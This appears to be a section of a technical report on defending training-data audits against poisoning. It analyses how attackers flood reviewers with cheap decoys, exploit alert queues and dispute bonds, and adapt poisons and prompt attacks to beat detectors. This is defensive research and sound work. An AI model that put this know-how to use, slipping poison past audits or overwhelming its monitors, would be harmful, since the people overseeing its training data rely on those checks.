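About seven decoys a day, costing $35, are enough to make attacking at full strength the attacker's best option. An attacker who was already adapting to the threshold gains about $9,000 a day from 20 decoys, going from $7,400 to $16,400.

These figures assume that the attacker can prepare only one poisoned batch a day. That is reasonable if effective poison takes much more work than a decoy. If it doesn't, the attacker should poison the decoys as well.

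Auditing the highest scores first would probably be worse for the company than choosing at random. The attacker can make all 20 decoys score higher than the poison, because a decoy can be as odd as the attacker likes while poison has to stay effective. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) similarly warns that an attacker who adapts can easily exploit fixed priorities for security alerts.

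### Accepting or holding unaudited batches

With 23 alerts a day and six audits, the backlog grows by about 17 batches a day. After a 30-day flood, which costs the attacker $3,000, about 510 batches are waiting. Normal alerts take up three of the six daily audits, so the company would need almost six months to clear the backlog after the flood stopped. The attacker could keep the backlog from shrinking by sending three decoys a day, at a total cost of $15 a day.

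If the company accepts the waiting batches, the model trains on them and the attacker gets the results in the table above. The company could still audit them later, but if it found poison after training, it might have to pay $20,000 to retrain.

If the company holds the batches instead, flooding no longer helps the poison get through. The attacker goes back to a strength of 1.7 and does about $7,400 of damage a day, all of it through batches the trigger misses. But the flood now delays honest contributors. If the company audits batches in the order they arrive, an honest batch flagged on the thirtieth day waits about 85 days. In practice, the delays would often fall on the same people, because a contributor with unusual data, such as someone who writes in a rare dialect, will tend to set off the trigger repeatedly.

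Holding saves about $9,000 a day in damage and blocks between one and two honest batches. Even if those batches never leave the queue, holding is still better unless an honest batch is worth more than about $5,500. Few batches in this example are probably worth that much, but rare medical records could be. Holding also helps an attacker who only wants to obstruct the company, since the attacker can delay honest data without submitting any poison.

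### An attack on an alert queue

*Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tests how well a security team's inspection system withstands an attacker who deliberately fills its queue. It simulates a centre based on operations at the US Army Research Laboratory. An average of 1,919 alerts arrive every hour and analysts can inspect 1,920, so extra alerts soon pile up. Overtime and on-call staff can provide up to 28,800 extra inspections in each two-week period. The centre aims to keep the average wait below four hours, which corresponds to a backlog of 4,350 alerts.

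The attacker could only add alerts and had a fixed supply of them for the two weeks, but it always knew the size of the backlog and how much of the reserve was left. The defender's main policy came from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Shah and colleagues used the same method to train an attacker against the finished policy.

They also tried two simpler policies. Neither used the reserve until the wait exceeded two hours. The mild policy then used just enough extra inspections to bring the wait back to two hours, while the strong policy used enough to bring it down to one. The table shows the results of 500 simulated runs for each attack.

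| Defender's policy | Attacker's extra alerts | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | As many as the reserve, with a daily limit | Under two hours throughout |
| Learned | As many as the reserve, no daily limit | Under two hours 97% of the time, never above three |
| Mild or strong rule | As many as the reserve, no daily limit | Between three and four hours at worst |
| Learned | 10% more than the reserve, with a daily limit | Above four hours 22% of the time |
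| Learned | Sent in groups of 30, with a daily limit | Above four hours 12% of the time |
| Learned, then retrained | Sent in groups of 30, with a daily limit | Under two hours 95% of the time |

The size of the attacker's supply mattered most. If the reserve is at least as large as that supply, a defender who never uses more than one extra inspection per extra alert can't run out first. Shah and colleagues use this argument to prove a guarantee for the mild rule, though it holds only if the analysts work at a constant rate. They also prove that no policy works well against an attacker whose supply exceeds the reserve by more than 4,800 alerts. This attacker can push the wait almost to the four-hour limit by sending 2,400 extra alerts an hour for 14 hours. In the simulation, a supply 10% larger than the reserve was enough to beat the learned policy. The reserve ran out towards the end of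 the two weeks, and the backlog then stayed high.

The attacker exploited a rounding problem by sending alerts in groups of 30. The centre has to call in an analyst for at least 15 minutes, so it uses its reserve in blocks of 60 inspections. In the original model, the attacker also sent alerts in blocks of 60. Once the attacker could send 30 at a time, a few extra alerts made the centre use a disproportionate number of inspections, and its reserve ran out while the attacker still had alerts left.

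Shah and colleagues then retrained the defender on examples of this attack. The new policy let the backlog run higher on average, which preserved the reserve. Among the simple policies, the mild rule also performed well, while the strong rule ran out of inspections. Further training of the attacker revealed no other weakness, but this method may miss some attacks.

The experiment counts alerts and inspections but not their cost, which makes the contest look more even than it would be for the company. To keep up with the attacker, the company would need another $1,000 audit for every $5 decoy.

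### Feints and human attention

In Shah and colleagues' simulation, every inspection takes the same time, however busy the analysts are. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) looks instead at how a flood affects an analyst's concentration. Huang and Zhu call an attack "informational denial of service" when it overloads people with feints, which set off alerts but do little harm, so that they miss the real attacks. In one example, an attacker repeatedly enters the wrong password for a database while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor.

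In the simplest version of their model, an operator drops the current alert whenever a new one arrives. If alerts arrive at random at an average rate r, and an inspection takes time d, the chance of finishing it is

e^(−r × d).

Suppose an inspection takes ten minutes. If an alert arrives every 20 minutes on average, the operator finishes 61% of inspections. If one arrives every five minutes, the operator finishes only 14%. This share depends on the alert rate r multiplied by the inspection time d, so doubling the inspection time does as much harm as doubling the number of alerts. An attacker therefore needs fewer feints if each one is harder to judge.

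Huang and Zhu then let software hide some alerts so that the operator can concentrate. In the five-minute case, suppose the software hides the next two alerts whenever an inspection starts. The operator then inspects only one alert in three but finishes 68% of those inspections. That makes about 23 finished inspections per 100 alerts, compared with 14 when the software hides nothing. Hiding four alerts at a time raises the completion rate to 95% but lowers the total to 19. In their own case study, risk was likewise lowest when the operator ignored a moderate number of alerts, except when the harm from a missed alert far outweighed the benefit of a correct decision. In that case, it was better to look at every alert briefly.

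*RADAMS* adds operator stress to the model. Operators work well under moderate pressure but become less efficient once too many alerts arrive during an inspection. In simulations, a program that learned when to hide alerts reduced the risk by up to 20%.

The attacker's best mix of feints and real attacks depended on their relative cost. Huang and Zhu gave the attacker $270 per 24-hour shift and set the cost of a real attack at four cents. When a feint cost a tenth as much, the risk kept rising with the share of feints. Hiding alerts no longer helped once feints made up more than 80% of the mix. When a feint cost half as much as a real attack, a roughly even mix did the most harm. A data poisoner would face the same choice in how to mix harmless and poisoned submissions.

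They also describe an "attacker's dilemma", in which attacking more often does more harm but raises the attacker's costs exponentially. But in their own budget formula, costs grow only in proportion to the number of attacks. Doubling the flood only doubles the cost, which poses little dilemma when decoys cost $5 each.

All of these results come from formulas and simulations. Huang and Zhu chose the parameters, basing some on earlier studies, and didn't test the model on human operators.

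### From security alerts to training data

Some of the assumptions in these experiments carry over to training data. In both settings, the defender has a limited number of inspections and can't tell a decoy from a real attack without inspecting it. A decoy can also take far fewer resources to produce than to inspect. Shah and colleagues' result about budgets depends on little else, so it should also hold for data audits. Unlike their attacker, a contributor can't see the whole queue, but could estimate its length from how long the company takes to accept a flagged batch.

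The assumption about urgency applies less well to training data. Reactor operators have to respond while an attack is under way, whereas a company can usually hold a batch of data for weeks before training on it. Holding data isn't a realistic option for systems that learn continuously, such as an agent that may use a note minutes after storing it.

Interruptions should also matter less, because an auditor can finish one batch before starting the next. Fatigue is more likely to be a problem. The worked example assumes that an audit always finds poison, but an auditor who has just read dozens of odd, harmless batches may well read the next one less carefully. If auditors found only 80% of the poison they examined during a flood, the detection rate would fall from 22% to about 18%. In this example, fatigue reduces detection much less than the shortage of audits does.

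Attackers also need different resources. In Shah and colleagues' simulation, the only limit on the attacker was the supply of alerts. A data contributor needs accounts. How easily they can send decoys therefore depends largely on how hard the company makes it to open an account and how many batches each account can send.

### The nearest documented case

There seems to be no published case of anyone flooding a process for verifying training data, though a company that suffered such an attack might not disclose it. The closest known example comes from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the official repository for Python software, which held 448,941 projects at the time, according to The Stack. On 20 May 2023, its administrators stopped accepting new users and projects. The Hacker News (2023) quotes their explanation that the volume of malicious users and projects "has outpaced our ability to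 respond to it in a timely fashion". Several administrators were on leave at the time.

Computing's *PyPI repository restored after temporarily suspending new activity* reports that the freeze lasted about 29 hours and that an automated attack may have caused it. The administrators didn't say what the attackers wanted. The attackers may have been trying only to spread malware, not to exhaust the people who check for it, but the effect on the administrators was the same. Honest newcomers also couldn't register until the freeze ended.

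PyPI's administrators suspended new registrations again on 27 December, according to a copy of its status page, Pingoru's *Python Package Index incident* (2023). They gave the same reason and again mentioned colleagues on leave. This time the suspension lasted almost six days. Attackers who did want to exhaust a team of reviewers could therefore save money by waiting for the holidays, when they would need fewer decoys to exceed the team's capacity.

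## Keeping verification working under flooding

Flooding works because a decoy costs the attacker $5 to send and the company $1,000 to audit. It is easier for the company to lower its audit cost than to raise the attacker's cost, because lowering the audit cost takes no cooperation from contributors.

### Cheaper checks first

Suppose the company adds a quick check between the anomaly score and the audit. The check costs $50, clears 90% of harmless batches and sends 95% of poisoned ones to the auditors. The table shows its effect on a day with 20 decoys, when the attacker chooses the best strength in each case.

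| | Audits only | Quick check, then audits |
|---|---|---|
| Batches waiting for an audit | 23 | 3 |
| Chance of catching full-strength poison | 22% | 80% |
| Attacker's best strength | 3 | 1.7 |
| Expected damage | $16,400 | $7,600 |
| Cost of checks and audits | $6,000 | $3,700 |

The quick check almost cancels the effect of the flood. Even without decoys, it would save the company about two audits a day, or roughly $1,700 after subtracting the cost of the checks and the poison they miss.

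An attacker can respond by sending more decoys. Each decoy now costs the company $150 on average, because every one gets a $50 check and one in ten also gets a $1,000 audit. This lowers the cost ratio from 200 to 30. The six daily audits are enough for up to about 50 decoys a day, and the attacker would have to send more than 200 a day to bring the detection rate back down to 22%. That would cost the attacker about $1,000 a day, but it would cost the company over $10,000 a day in quick checks.

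The attacker could also design decoys to fail the quick check. This is easy if the check is another measure of how odd a batch looks, because the same odd batch can cross both thresholds. It is harder if the check measures harm, for example by training a small model with and without the batch and comparing the results. A decoy that fails such a test has to resemble working poison, and the attacker may lose the account that sent it.

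Another kind of quick check compares new data with data that the auditors have already examined. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested this on images with correct labels and small changes to their pixels. Their program turns each image into a list of 256 numbers and measures the similarity between lists on a scale from −1 to 1. It then gives every unaudited image a score:

score = (total weight of the verified poisons) / (total weight of all verified images).

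The weight of a verified image is e^(τ × similarity), where τ is a number the program learned beforehand from a separate set of images. The program removes any image that scores 0.5 or more.

Their verified set for CIFAR-10 had only 22 images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. Because clean images outnumber poisoned ones by ten to one, the program removes an image only if it is more similar to the poisoned images than to the clean ones by at least about ln(10)/τ. Han and colleagues report values of 13 and 3.5 for τ in what appears to be the same setting, so the required gap is either 0.18 or 0.66.

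In attacks meant to make a model misclassify one chosen image, the program found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials, compared with 15% to 100% without a defence. Checking all 50,000 training images took four minutes. The program removed 1.5% to 2.0% of the data, and 35% to 51% of what it removed was clean. Accuracy on other images fell by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points.

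The results were weaker elsewhere. Four backdoor attacks that had worked about 90% of the time or more still worked 13% to 46% of the time after cleaning. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the program found only about half of the poison. The attack's success rate there fell from 30% to 10%, but each rate is based on only 20 trials.

The figure of 22 images also understates the work. With one poisoned image in every 100, finding two takes about 200 inspections on average if the inspector picks at random and never makes a mistake. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poison of this kind. At that miss rate, finding two would take about 1,400 inspections. A company that already audits flagged batches would collect verified poison anyway, but it should also verify clean data of every type. The program removed about 200 clean images when the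 verified clean images came evenly from the ten classes, and 1,500 to 2,200 when they came at random from the whole dataset.

This method suits a company flooded with decoys, because a decoy that is merely odd doesn't resemble known poison. The attacker's best response is probably to make the poisons unlike one another, though this makes each one somewhat less effective. Han and colleagues discuss this response but didn't test it. They also didn't test what happens if an auditor wrongly verifies a poisoned image as clean, and their experiments used only images.

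### Choosing which alerts to audit

If more alerts remain than the company can audit, it has to choose among them. Choosing at random is simple and keeps the attacker from predicting which alerts the company will audit, but a flood of alerts from one group of contributors then uses up audits that the company needs for the others.

The company can prevent this by reserving some audits for each source. Suppose 70 of the daily batches come from established contributors and 30 from new accounts, and all 20 decoys come from new accounts. The company reserves three audits for established contributors and uses any left over on new accounts. The chance of catching full-strength poison then rises from 22% to 79% if it arrives through an established account, but falls to 18% if it arrives through a new one. The attacker will therefore send the poison through whichever source is easiest to flood. A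 reserve protects only the other sources, but the company can then hold unaudited batches from the flooded source without delaying everyone else.

Many security teams instead rank alerts by priority and work down the list. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* shows how this can fail with Suricata, an open-source program that raises alerts when network traffic matches known patterns. In its main test, a defender could inspect about 1,000 alerts each half-hour. The two top-priority alert types that remained in the test produced some 48,000 false alarms in that time, so a defender who followed Suricata's ranking would never reach anything else. Four of the seven attacks in the test set off no top-priority alerts, which means an attacker who knew the ranking could use any of them without risk of detection.

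The researchers trained a policy for choosing alerts by treating the problem as a game. The attacker sees every waiting alert and knows the defender's policy, but not the defender's random choices in the current round. The defender sees only how many alerts of each type are waiting. The training went as follows:

1. Give each player one simple policy, which divides the player's budget evenly.
2. Find the equilibrium of the game in which the players can use only the policies they have so far, mixed at random.
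3. Train a new policy for each player, by trial and error, to do as well as possible against the other player's mix.
4. Add the new policies to the game and repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither player gains much from a new one.

This took fewer than 15 rounds. In the Suricata test, the defender's losses were about 50% lower than with an even split of inspections among alert types, and the even split was itself much better than Suricata's ranking. In a smaller test on credit card fraud, losses were typically at least 25% lower than with the alternatives. When the defender misjudged the attacker's budget, losses rose by only about 5% in the Suricata test and by less than 10% in the fraud test.

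Part of the gain arises because one network attack can raise many alerts, and the researchers assume that inspecting any of them exposes the attack. Their password-guessing attack raised 1,230 alerts of a type that normally has 7,200 false alarms, so ten random inspections of that type would catch it 79% of the time. Their web attack raised only six alerts among 1,600 false alarms, and ten inspections would catch it 4% of the time. A good policy therefore uses fewer inspections on attacks that raise many alerts, which leaves more for attacks that raise few. A poisoned batch raises a single alert, so the company would gain less, unless it could link batches from the same attacker and expose them all with one audit.

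The trained policy did not always perform best. An older method had losses 8% to 13% lower against an attacker who greedily chose the most damaging attacks, but an attacker who adapted could exploit that method. In the tests, ordinary traffic produced false alarms at a fixed average rate. Every attack used some of the attacker's resources, and the attacker could not add decoys that used fewer. The results therefore apply more to a defender with too many alerts than to one being flooded deliberately.

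### Ignoring some alerts on purpose

The previous section described how an operator can finish more inspections if software hides some incoming alerts. RADAMS, Huang and Zhu's program for this, uses the outcomes of past inspections to learn how many alerts to hide. Whenever the operator opens an alert, RADAMS can make up to three of the next ones less noticeable.

Hiding three alerts every time reduced risk by up to 20%. When Huang and Zhu raised the cost of an unfinished or ignored alert, the program hid fewer alerts while the operator was inspecting one that was probably harmless, but still hid three while the operator was inspecting a probable attack. The benefit was largest for operators who lost concentration easily, and fell from about $200 to $50 for operators who could cope with two interruptions.

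The attacker's budget explains why hiding alerts eventually stops helping. When feints cost a tenth as much as real attacks, an attacker in the simulation who sends 80% feints can trigger about 24,000 alerts a day, or one every 3.6 seconds. Hiding three alerts gives the operator about 14 seconds before the next visible one, but inspecting a real attack takes 15 to 20 seconds on average. If feints cost half as much as real attacks, even an attacker who sent only feints could trigger just one alert every 6.4 seconds, and hiding three would give the operator about 26 seconds. Making feints more expensive therefore also makes hiding alerts more effective.

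Since new batches needn't interrupt a data auditor, the company has no need to hide alerts. But it must choose between doing six full audits and dividing the same time among all 23 flagged batches, which would give each about a quarter of an audit. Dividing the time is better only if a quarter-length audit finds poison more than 26% of the time. Full inspections do better in Huang and Zhu's model because unfinished ones count for nothing. Shorter audits may be better if the most revealing tests come first.

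Ignoring alerts is risky because some of them are real. An attacker who knew how RADAMS worked could send a feint that looks serious and immediately follow it with a real attack, which the program would then hide. The simulated attackers could change how often they attacked and how many feints they sent, but they didn't plan such sequences.

### Limits on contributors

Limiting how many batches an account can send each day does little in the example. The attacker needs 20 accounts to send 20 decoys a day but can reuse the same accounts every day, so after ten days the price per decoy is $5 again.

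A limit on alerts is stricter. The company could audit only the first few flagged batches from each account in any 30 days and set the rest aside unaudited. An honest contributor who submits one batch a day sets off an average of 0.7 false alarms in 30 days, so some honest contributors would also reach a low limit.

| Alerts audited per account in 30 days | Honest daily contributors who exceed the limit | Accounts needed for 20 decoys a day | Cost of the accounts |
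|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 600 | $30,000 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 200 | $10,000 |
| 10 | Almost none | 60 | $3,000 |

A limit of three seems the best of these, because it more than triples the cost of the flood and affects only one honest contributor in 200. But that contributor probably has unusual data and would reach the limit repeatedly.

The attacker pays these costs only once. The accounts survive the month and can send new decoys in the next, so the average monthly cost falls the longer the flood lasts. An attacker who only wants to keep an existing backlog from shrinking needs fewer accounts. Three decoys a day were enough to do this, which takes 30 accounts, or $1,500, with a limit of three alerts per account.

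All such limits depend on how much a false identity costs. If accounts cost $1 instead of $50, the 200 accounts in the table would cost $200. The company can make false accounts harder to get by checking identity documents, allowing one account per bank account, or making new contributors wait before it audits their data. A patient attacker can get around the wait by opening accounts early, and the checks and delays also burden honest newcomers.

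### Charging for alerts

Instead of counting accounts, the company could make contributors pay. The mildest version is a deposit that a contributor loses only if an audit finds poison. Like other penalties for poisoning, it doesn't stop attackers from submitting harmless decoys.

Such a deposit does tie up the attacker's money. If the company holds $1,000 per batch for a week, 20 decoys a day keep $140,000 locked up. At 5% interest a year, the attacker loses about $19 a day in interest, or about $1 per decoy. The deposit would stop an attacker who couldn't raise $140,000, but it would also exclude honest contributors who couldn't spare $1,000.

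Charging $1,000 for every alert, whatever the audit finds, makes the attacker pay for the audits. Twenty decoys a day would cost the attacker $20,000 and add only about $9,000 in damage. In the worked example, any charge above about $560 would make flooding unprofitable, because the extra damage per decoy peaks at about that amount, with about 11 decoys a day. An attacker who wanted only to waste the company's time might still pay.

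About two honest contributors set off the trigger on an average day, and they also pay the charge. Someone who sends one batch a day would pay about $8,300 a year for false alarms. The company could refund the charge when an audit finds no poison, but it would then refund the charge on decoys too.

It could instead pay every contributor $23 more per batch, the average cost of false alarms. Typical contributors would then break even over time, and the attacker would still lose about $977 on each decoy. But a contributor whose unusual data set off the trigger one time in five would lose $177 per batch on average. An attacker could also open accounts and send bland batches that never crossed the threshold, just to collect the extra $23.

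### Dispute protocols on blockchains

Blockchain designers have worked on a similar flooding problem for several years. An optimistic rollup processes transactions away from a main blockchain, such as Ethereum, and reports only the results to it. The blockchain accepts a result unless someone disputes it within a set period, usually a week. Repeating the whole computation on the blockchain to settle a dispute would cost too much, so the two sides compare their records at the halfway point, then halfway through the part where they differ, and so on. About 40 comparisons can narrow a computation of a trillion steps to the first step on which they disagree, and the blockchain checks only that step.

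An attacker can flood this process with false claims until the honest side runs out of money or computing power. Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024), in *Dave*, describe a protocol that lets one honest participant outlast a very large number of them:

1. Everyone who makes a claim posts a bond, a sum that they can lose. The claim must commit to every intermediate result, so that nobody can post the correct claim and then lose the dispute on purpose.
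2. The protocol divides the claims into small groups, and each claim plays a match against every other claim in its group.
3. A claim that fails to win its group gets a mark against it. The protocol removes a claim only after several marks, because an attacker may have blocked an honest participant's messages during one match.
4. The protocol puts claims with similar numbers of marks into new groups and repeats the process until one claim is left.

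Most of the false claims face one another, so the attacker's own claims eliminate many of them. With groups of eight, the honest participant plays at most seven matches at a time, however many false claims there are, and posts only one bond. The table shows the longest disputes that Nehab and colleagues calculated for groups of this size.

| Number of false claims | Longest dispute | Longest dispute if the attacker also blocks messages |
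|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17 days | 29 days |
| 65,536 | 25 days | 40 days |
| 4.3 billion | 29 days | 47 days |

The attacker must post a bond for every claim, so going from 16 claims to 65,536 multiplies the cost by 4,096 but prolongs the dispute by only about half. Nehab and colleagues say that under BoLD, a rival protocol, the honest side needs at least 13.4% as much money as the attacker is willing to lose, and under Optimism, another rival, it needs at least 51%. They say disputes under their own protocol last two to five weeks, but the last column shows that blocked messages can make them longer. The figures also assume a particular attack strategy. It was the worst one in every case they could search completely, up to 4,096 claims, but their proof guarantees only a looser limit.

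*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (Lerner and Futoransky, 2025) uses the attacker's money more directly, by giving an honest participant who wins a dispute part of the loser's bond to fund the next round. If the number of disputes doubles each round, someone who can afford only one at the start can defeat about 1,000 challengers in ten rounds. A charge for alerts could fund the company's audits in the same way. At $1,000 each, 20 decoys would pay for 20 more audits, though the company would still have to find the auditors in time. Lerner and Futoransky also warn that people who challenge false claims can run out of money if attackers open many disputes at once, so their protocol limits how often a new dispute can start, which can also slow honest users.

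Bonds deter an attacker only if the attacker really loses them. Lee (2025), in *Hollow Victory*, points out that in many rollups the winner of a dispute receives most of the loser's deposit. An attacker who makes a false claim can challenge it from a second account and win. If D is the deposit and α is the share that goes to the winner, the attacker loses only

(1 − α) × D.

With a deposit of $100,000 and α at 95%, the attack costs $5,000. The false claim still fails, but the attacker can repeat it cheaply, and honest challengers get nothing for their work.

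Lee shows that the attacker can recover most of the deposit even without a second account, by auctioning the right to win the dispute. Suppose the reward is $100,000 and nine challengers value it at between $99,000 and $100,000. If the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, the attacker receives about $99,800 on average. Lee probably overestimates how many challengers would bid, because his condition for joining compares the cost of taking part with the winner's gain, but losers pay that cost too. Even with only two bidders, the attacker would still receive about $99,300 on average.

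The company would face the same problem if it paid outside reviewers from its charges. If a reviewer received $900 of each $1,000 charge, an attacker who reviewed their own decoys would lose only $100 per decoy. If the company assigned reviewers at random, an attacker who controlled 5% of them would recover only $45 per decoy on average.

Dispute protocols work because a computation has one correct result and anyone can repeat it. At most one competing claim can be right, so the protocol can set the claims against each other and safely take the losers' bonds. Unusual batches of data, however, don't contradict each other and may all be sound. A harmless decoy makes no false claim, so a dispute would give the company no reason to take the sender's deposit. Even when a batch is poisoned, two competent auditors may disagree about it, and the harm may appear only after the company has trained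 a model on the batch together with other data.

A referee can still settle some facts about data this way, such as whether a program passes its tests, whether a formal proof is valid, or whether a file matches an earlier digital fingerprint of it. The company could ask contributors to state such facts when they send a batch, and keep their deposit if a statement is false. An attacker would then lose money on decoys with false statements, and the checks would take little work. But an attacker can also send decoys and poison with only true statements.

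## Testing a trigger before relying on it

Each defence described so far stops some attackers but not others. A company can best find out which attackers its own trigger stops by having someone try to beat it.

### The procedure

1. **Fix the rule.** Write down the scoring program, the threshold, the verification capacity, the penalties, and what happens to flagged batches that nobody has time to audit. Change none of these during the test.
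2. **State what the tester knows and can spend.** This includes money, accounts, days, and whether the tester can run the scoring program.
3. **Let the tester look for the best attack within that budget,** including attacks that only waste audits.
4. **Repeat the best attack on fresh data.** A tester who tries many attacks will find some that did well by luck.
5. **Compare the results with limits set before the test.** If the company then changes the rule, it has to test again.

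A test result holds only for attackers who know no more than the tester did. *TRIS* (2026), a defence for AI systems that look up documents before answering, distinguishes four levels of attacker knowledge. The attacker may be unaware of the defence, know its general design, know the model that judges the documents, or know the thresholds as well. The researchers tested only the first two levels and call this the most important gap in their evaluation. Han and colleagues similarly make no claim about an attacker who knows which images their auditors verified. Since attackers can often work out the threshold, the tester should know it from the start.

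*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tested a guard for AI agents by giving an automated attacker the same number of samples and three rounds of refinement, once without the guard and once against it. Attacks on private data succeeded 43.3% of the time without the guard and 8.3% with it. For the kind of attack that was hardest to stop, the rates were 53.3% and 43.3%. Because the attacker had the same budget both times, extra effort can't explain the differences. Three rounds is a small budget, though, and a determined attacker would probably do better.

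### Four measures

The company needs to know the worst expected damage, the false-alarm rate, the cost a tester can impose on it for each dollar the tester spends, and the time until verification capacity runs out. The table shows the expected damage in the worked example when the threshold is 2.1 and the tester can send one poisoned batch a day.

| What the tester can do | Strength | Chance of catching the poison | Expected damage a day |
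|---|---|---|---|
| Send only old attacks at full strength | 3 | 82% | $3,900 |
| Choose the strength, knowing the threshold | 1.7 | 36% | $7,800 |
| Same, and spend $100 a day on decoys | 3 | 22% | $16,500 |
| Score drafts before submitting | 3 | 0% | $21,000 |

A company that can bear $8,000 of damage a day could rely on this trigger against an attacker who knows the threshold, but not against one who also sends decoys. The damage in the last row is the same as with no trigger. Every test should include a comparison with no defence, because a defence can make results worse. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), some defended models did worse than an unprotected one.

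If the attacker wants the model to get one particular case wrong, the tester should choose the case that is easiest to poison. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that researchers usually report average success over random targets, which hides how much the targets differ in vulnerability. They show that measurements on a clean model can predict which targets are vulnerable.

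The false-alarm rate should be about 1.8% at this threshold. Measuring it accurately takes a lot of clean data. Even with 1,000 clean batches, the company would expect 18 false alarms, but chance alone could put the measured rate between 1.0% and 2.6%.

A tester who spends $100 on 20 decoys raises the company's daily cost from $9,900 to about $22,500, an increase of roughly $125 per dollar spent. The first few decoys trigger about $200 of audits per dollar, so the company should measure this ratio at several budgets.

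To measure how long audit capacity lasts, the company needs to define when it has run out, for example when 30 flagged batches are waiting for an audit. If the company holds unaudited batches, 20 decoys a day produce that backlog on the second day. Five decoys a day, which cost $25, take almost four weeks.

A company needs to test a retraining trigger by having someone send false drift or poisoned deletion requests. It can then measure how often this causes retraining and what the retraining costs. Korycki and Krawczyk propose testing drift detectors at several levels of false drift and combining the results into one measure of how much performance suffers.

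### Why old attacks mislead

Suppose the company is offered a second detector that catches all poison of strength 2.5 or more and none below it. It catches 100% of a set of old, full-strength attacks, while the trigger catches 82%. But an attacker who knows about the detector sends poison just below 2.5 every day and does $17,500 of damage, more than twice the $7,800 possible against the trigger. If the company compared detection rates only on the old attacks, it would choose the worse detector.

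Something similar has happened with defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against prompts that make models misbehave. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but once the attackers adapted, they beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

Adapting to a filter doesn't always help an attacker much. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) tested a filter for poisoned documents against adaptive attacks, which succeeded 22% of the time on average and 35% at most. They succeeded more often than earlier attacks did against the filter, but less often than attacks do when there is no filter. They also took a lot of computation.

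Some comparisons exaggerate the effect of adapting an attack to the defence. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average for one model, while the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. But the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 that they describe as vulnerable, so part of the gap may come from the choice of cases.

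Researchers have a mixed record of testing backdoor defences. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on these defences and found that about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. The newest of the five attacks most often used for testing dated from 2021. Most papers didn't discuss how the defence affects a model that contains no backdoor, and few reported how long it takes to run. Both omissions matter for a verification or retraining trigger, which will mostly handle clean data.

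Abad and colleagues also ran over 3,000 experiments. On ImageNet, only one of the defences they tested stopped the attacks while keeping the model accurate. On CIFAR-100, one of the oldest and simplest backdoor attacks succeeded 93.8% of the time against another defence. A tester should therefore try old attacks too, since a defence built for subtle attacks may miss crude ones.

### When the company's assumptions are wrong

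A test can show how the trigger performs against a given attacker, but not how common or motivated real attackers are. The company therefore also needs to know how much it would lose if its assumptions were wrong. In every row of this table, the attacker adapts to the threshold.

| True situation | Daily cost at a threshold of 2.1 | Best threshold | Daily cost at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
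| As assumed: one batch in 100 poisoned | $9,900 | 2.1 | $9,900 |
| One batch in 1,000 poisoned | $2,600 | 2.95 | $1,400 |
| One batch in 10 poisoned | $83,000 | 0.8 | $54,500 |
| One in 100 poisoned, but audits miss 20% of poison | $11,100 | 2.1 | $11,100 |

If poison is ten times rarer than the company assumed, using the trigger costs more than accepting every batch, which would cost only $2,100 a day. If poison is ten times more common, the company loses far more, and moving the threshold won't solve the problem because the best threshold would require 25 audits a day and the staff can do only six.

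The company can tell from its audits whether it has overestimated or underestimated how common poison is. At a threshold of 2.1, it should confirm about 11 poisoned batches in 30 days if its estimate is right, about one if poison is ten times rarer, and about 107 if it is ten times more common. This check doesn't work for attackers who score drafts.

When poison is rare, most alerts may be false, which can also change how staff respond to them. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion but also flags one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, it could flag only one harmless record in 100,000. Axelsson believed that staff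 would soon learn to ignore a detector whose alarms were mostly false. In the worked example, one alert in six is real if poison is as common as the company assumes, but only one in 50 if it is ten times rarer.

Audits that miss 20% of poison do little harm to the threshold rule. The attacker raises the poison's strength to 2.0, and the company's cost goes up by about $1,200 a day. The misses have a larger effect on deterrence, raising the random audit rate needed to deter full-strength poison by a quarter, from 10% to 12.5% if the penalty is $189,000. If the penalty is below $5,250, even auditing every batch wouldn't deter the attacker. The company can estimate the miss rate by secretly giving its auditors batches that it has poisoned itself. Auditing 50 such batches would cost $50,000 and give an estimate accurate to within about 11 percentage points.

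An attacker may also value an attack at more than the damage it does, for example because a competitor pays for it. If every unit of damage is worth twice as much to the attacker and there is no penalty, the best attack strength stays the same, because doubling all the gains doesn't change which is largest.

With a penalty, the same mistake can make deterrence fail. A threshold of 2.58 and a penalty of $189,000 are barely enough to deter an attacker who gains exactly what the company loses. An attacker who gains twice as much would send poison of strength 0.7 and do about $4,800 of damage a day. Lowering the threshold to 2.3 would deter this attacker and add only about half an audit a day. Since the margin requires so few extra audits here, the company should assume that attackers gain more than it loses.

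### Attackers who feign other preferences

A company could try to learn what attackers want from their behaviour instead of guessing. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) points out that an attacker keeps learning about a fixed defence while the defence learns nothing about the attacker. But an attacker who knows that the defender is learning can mislead the defender. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) describes how the player who moves second can imitate someone with different preferences. According to *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020), the gain from this deception can be arbitrarily large in some games.

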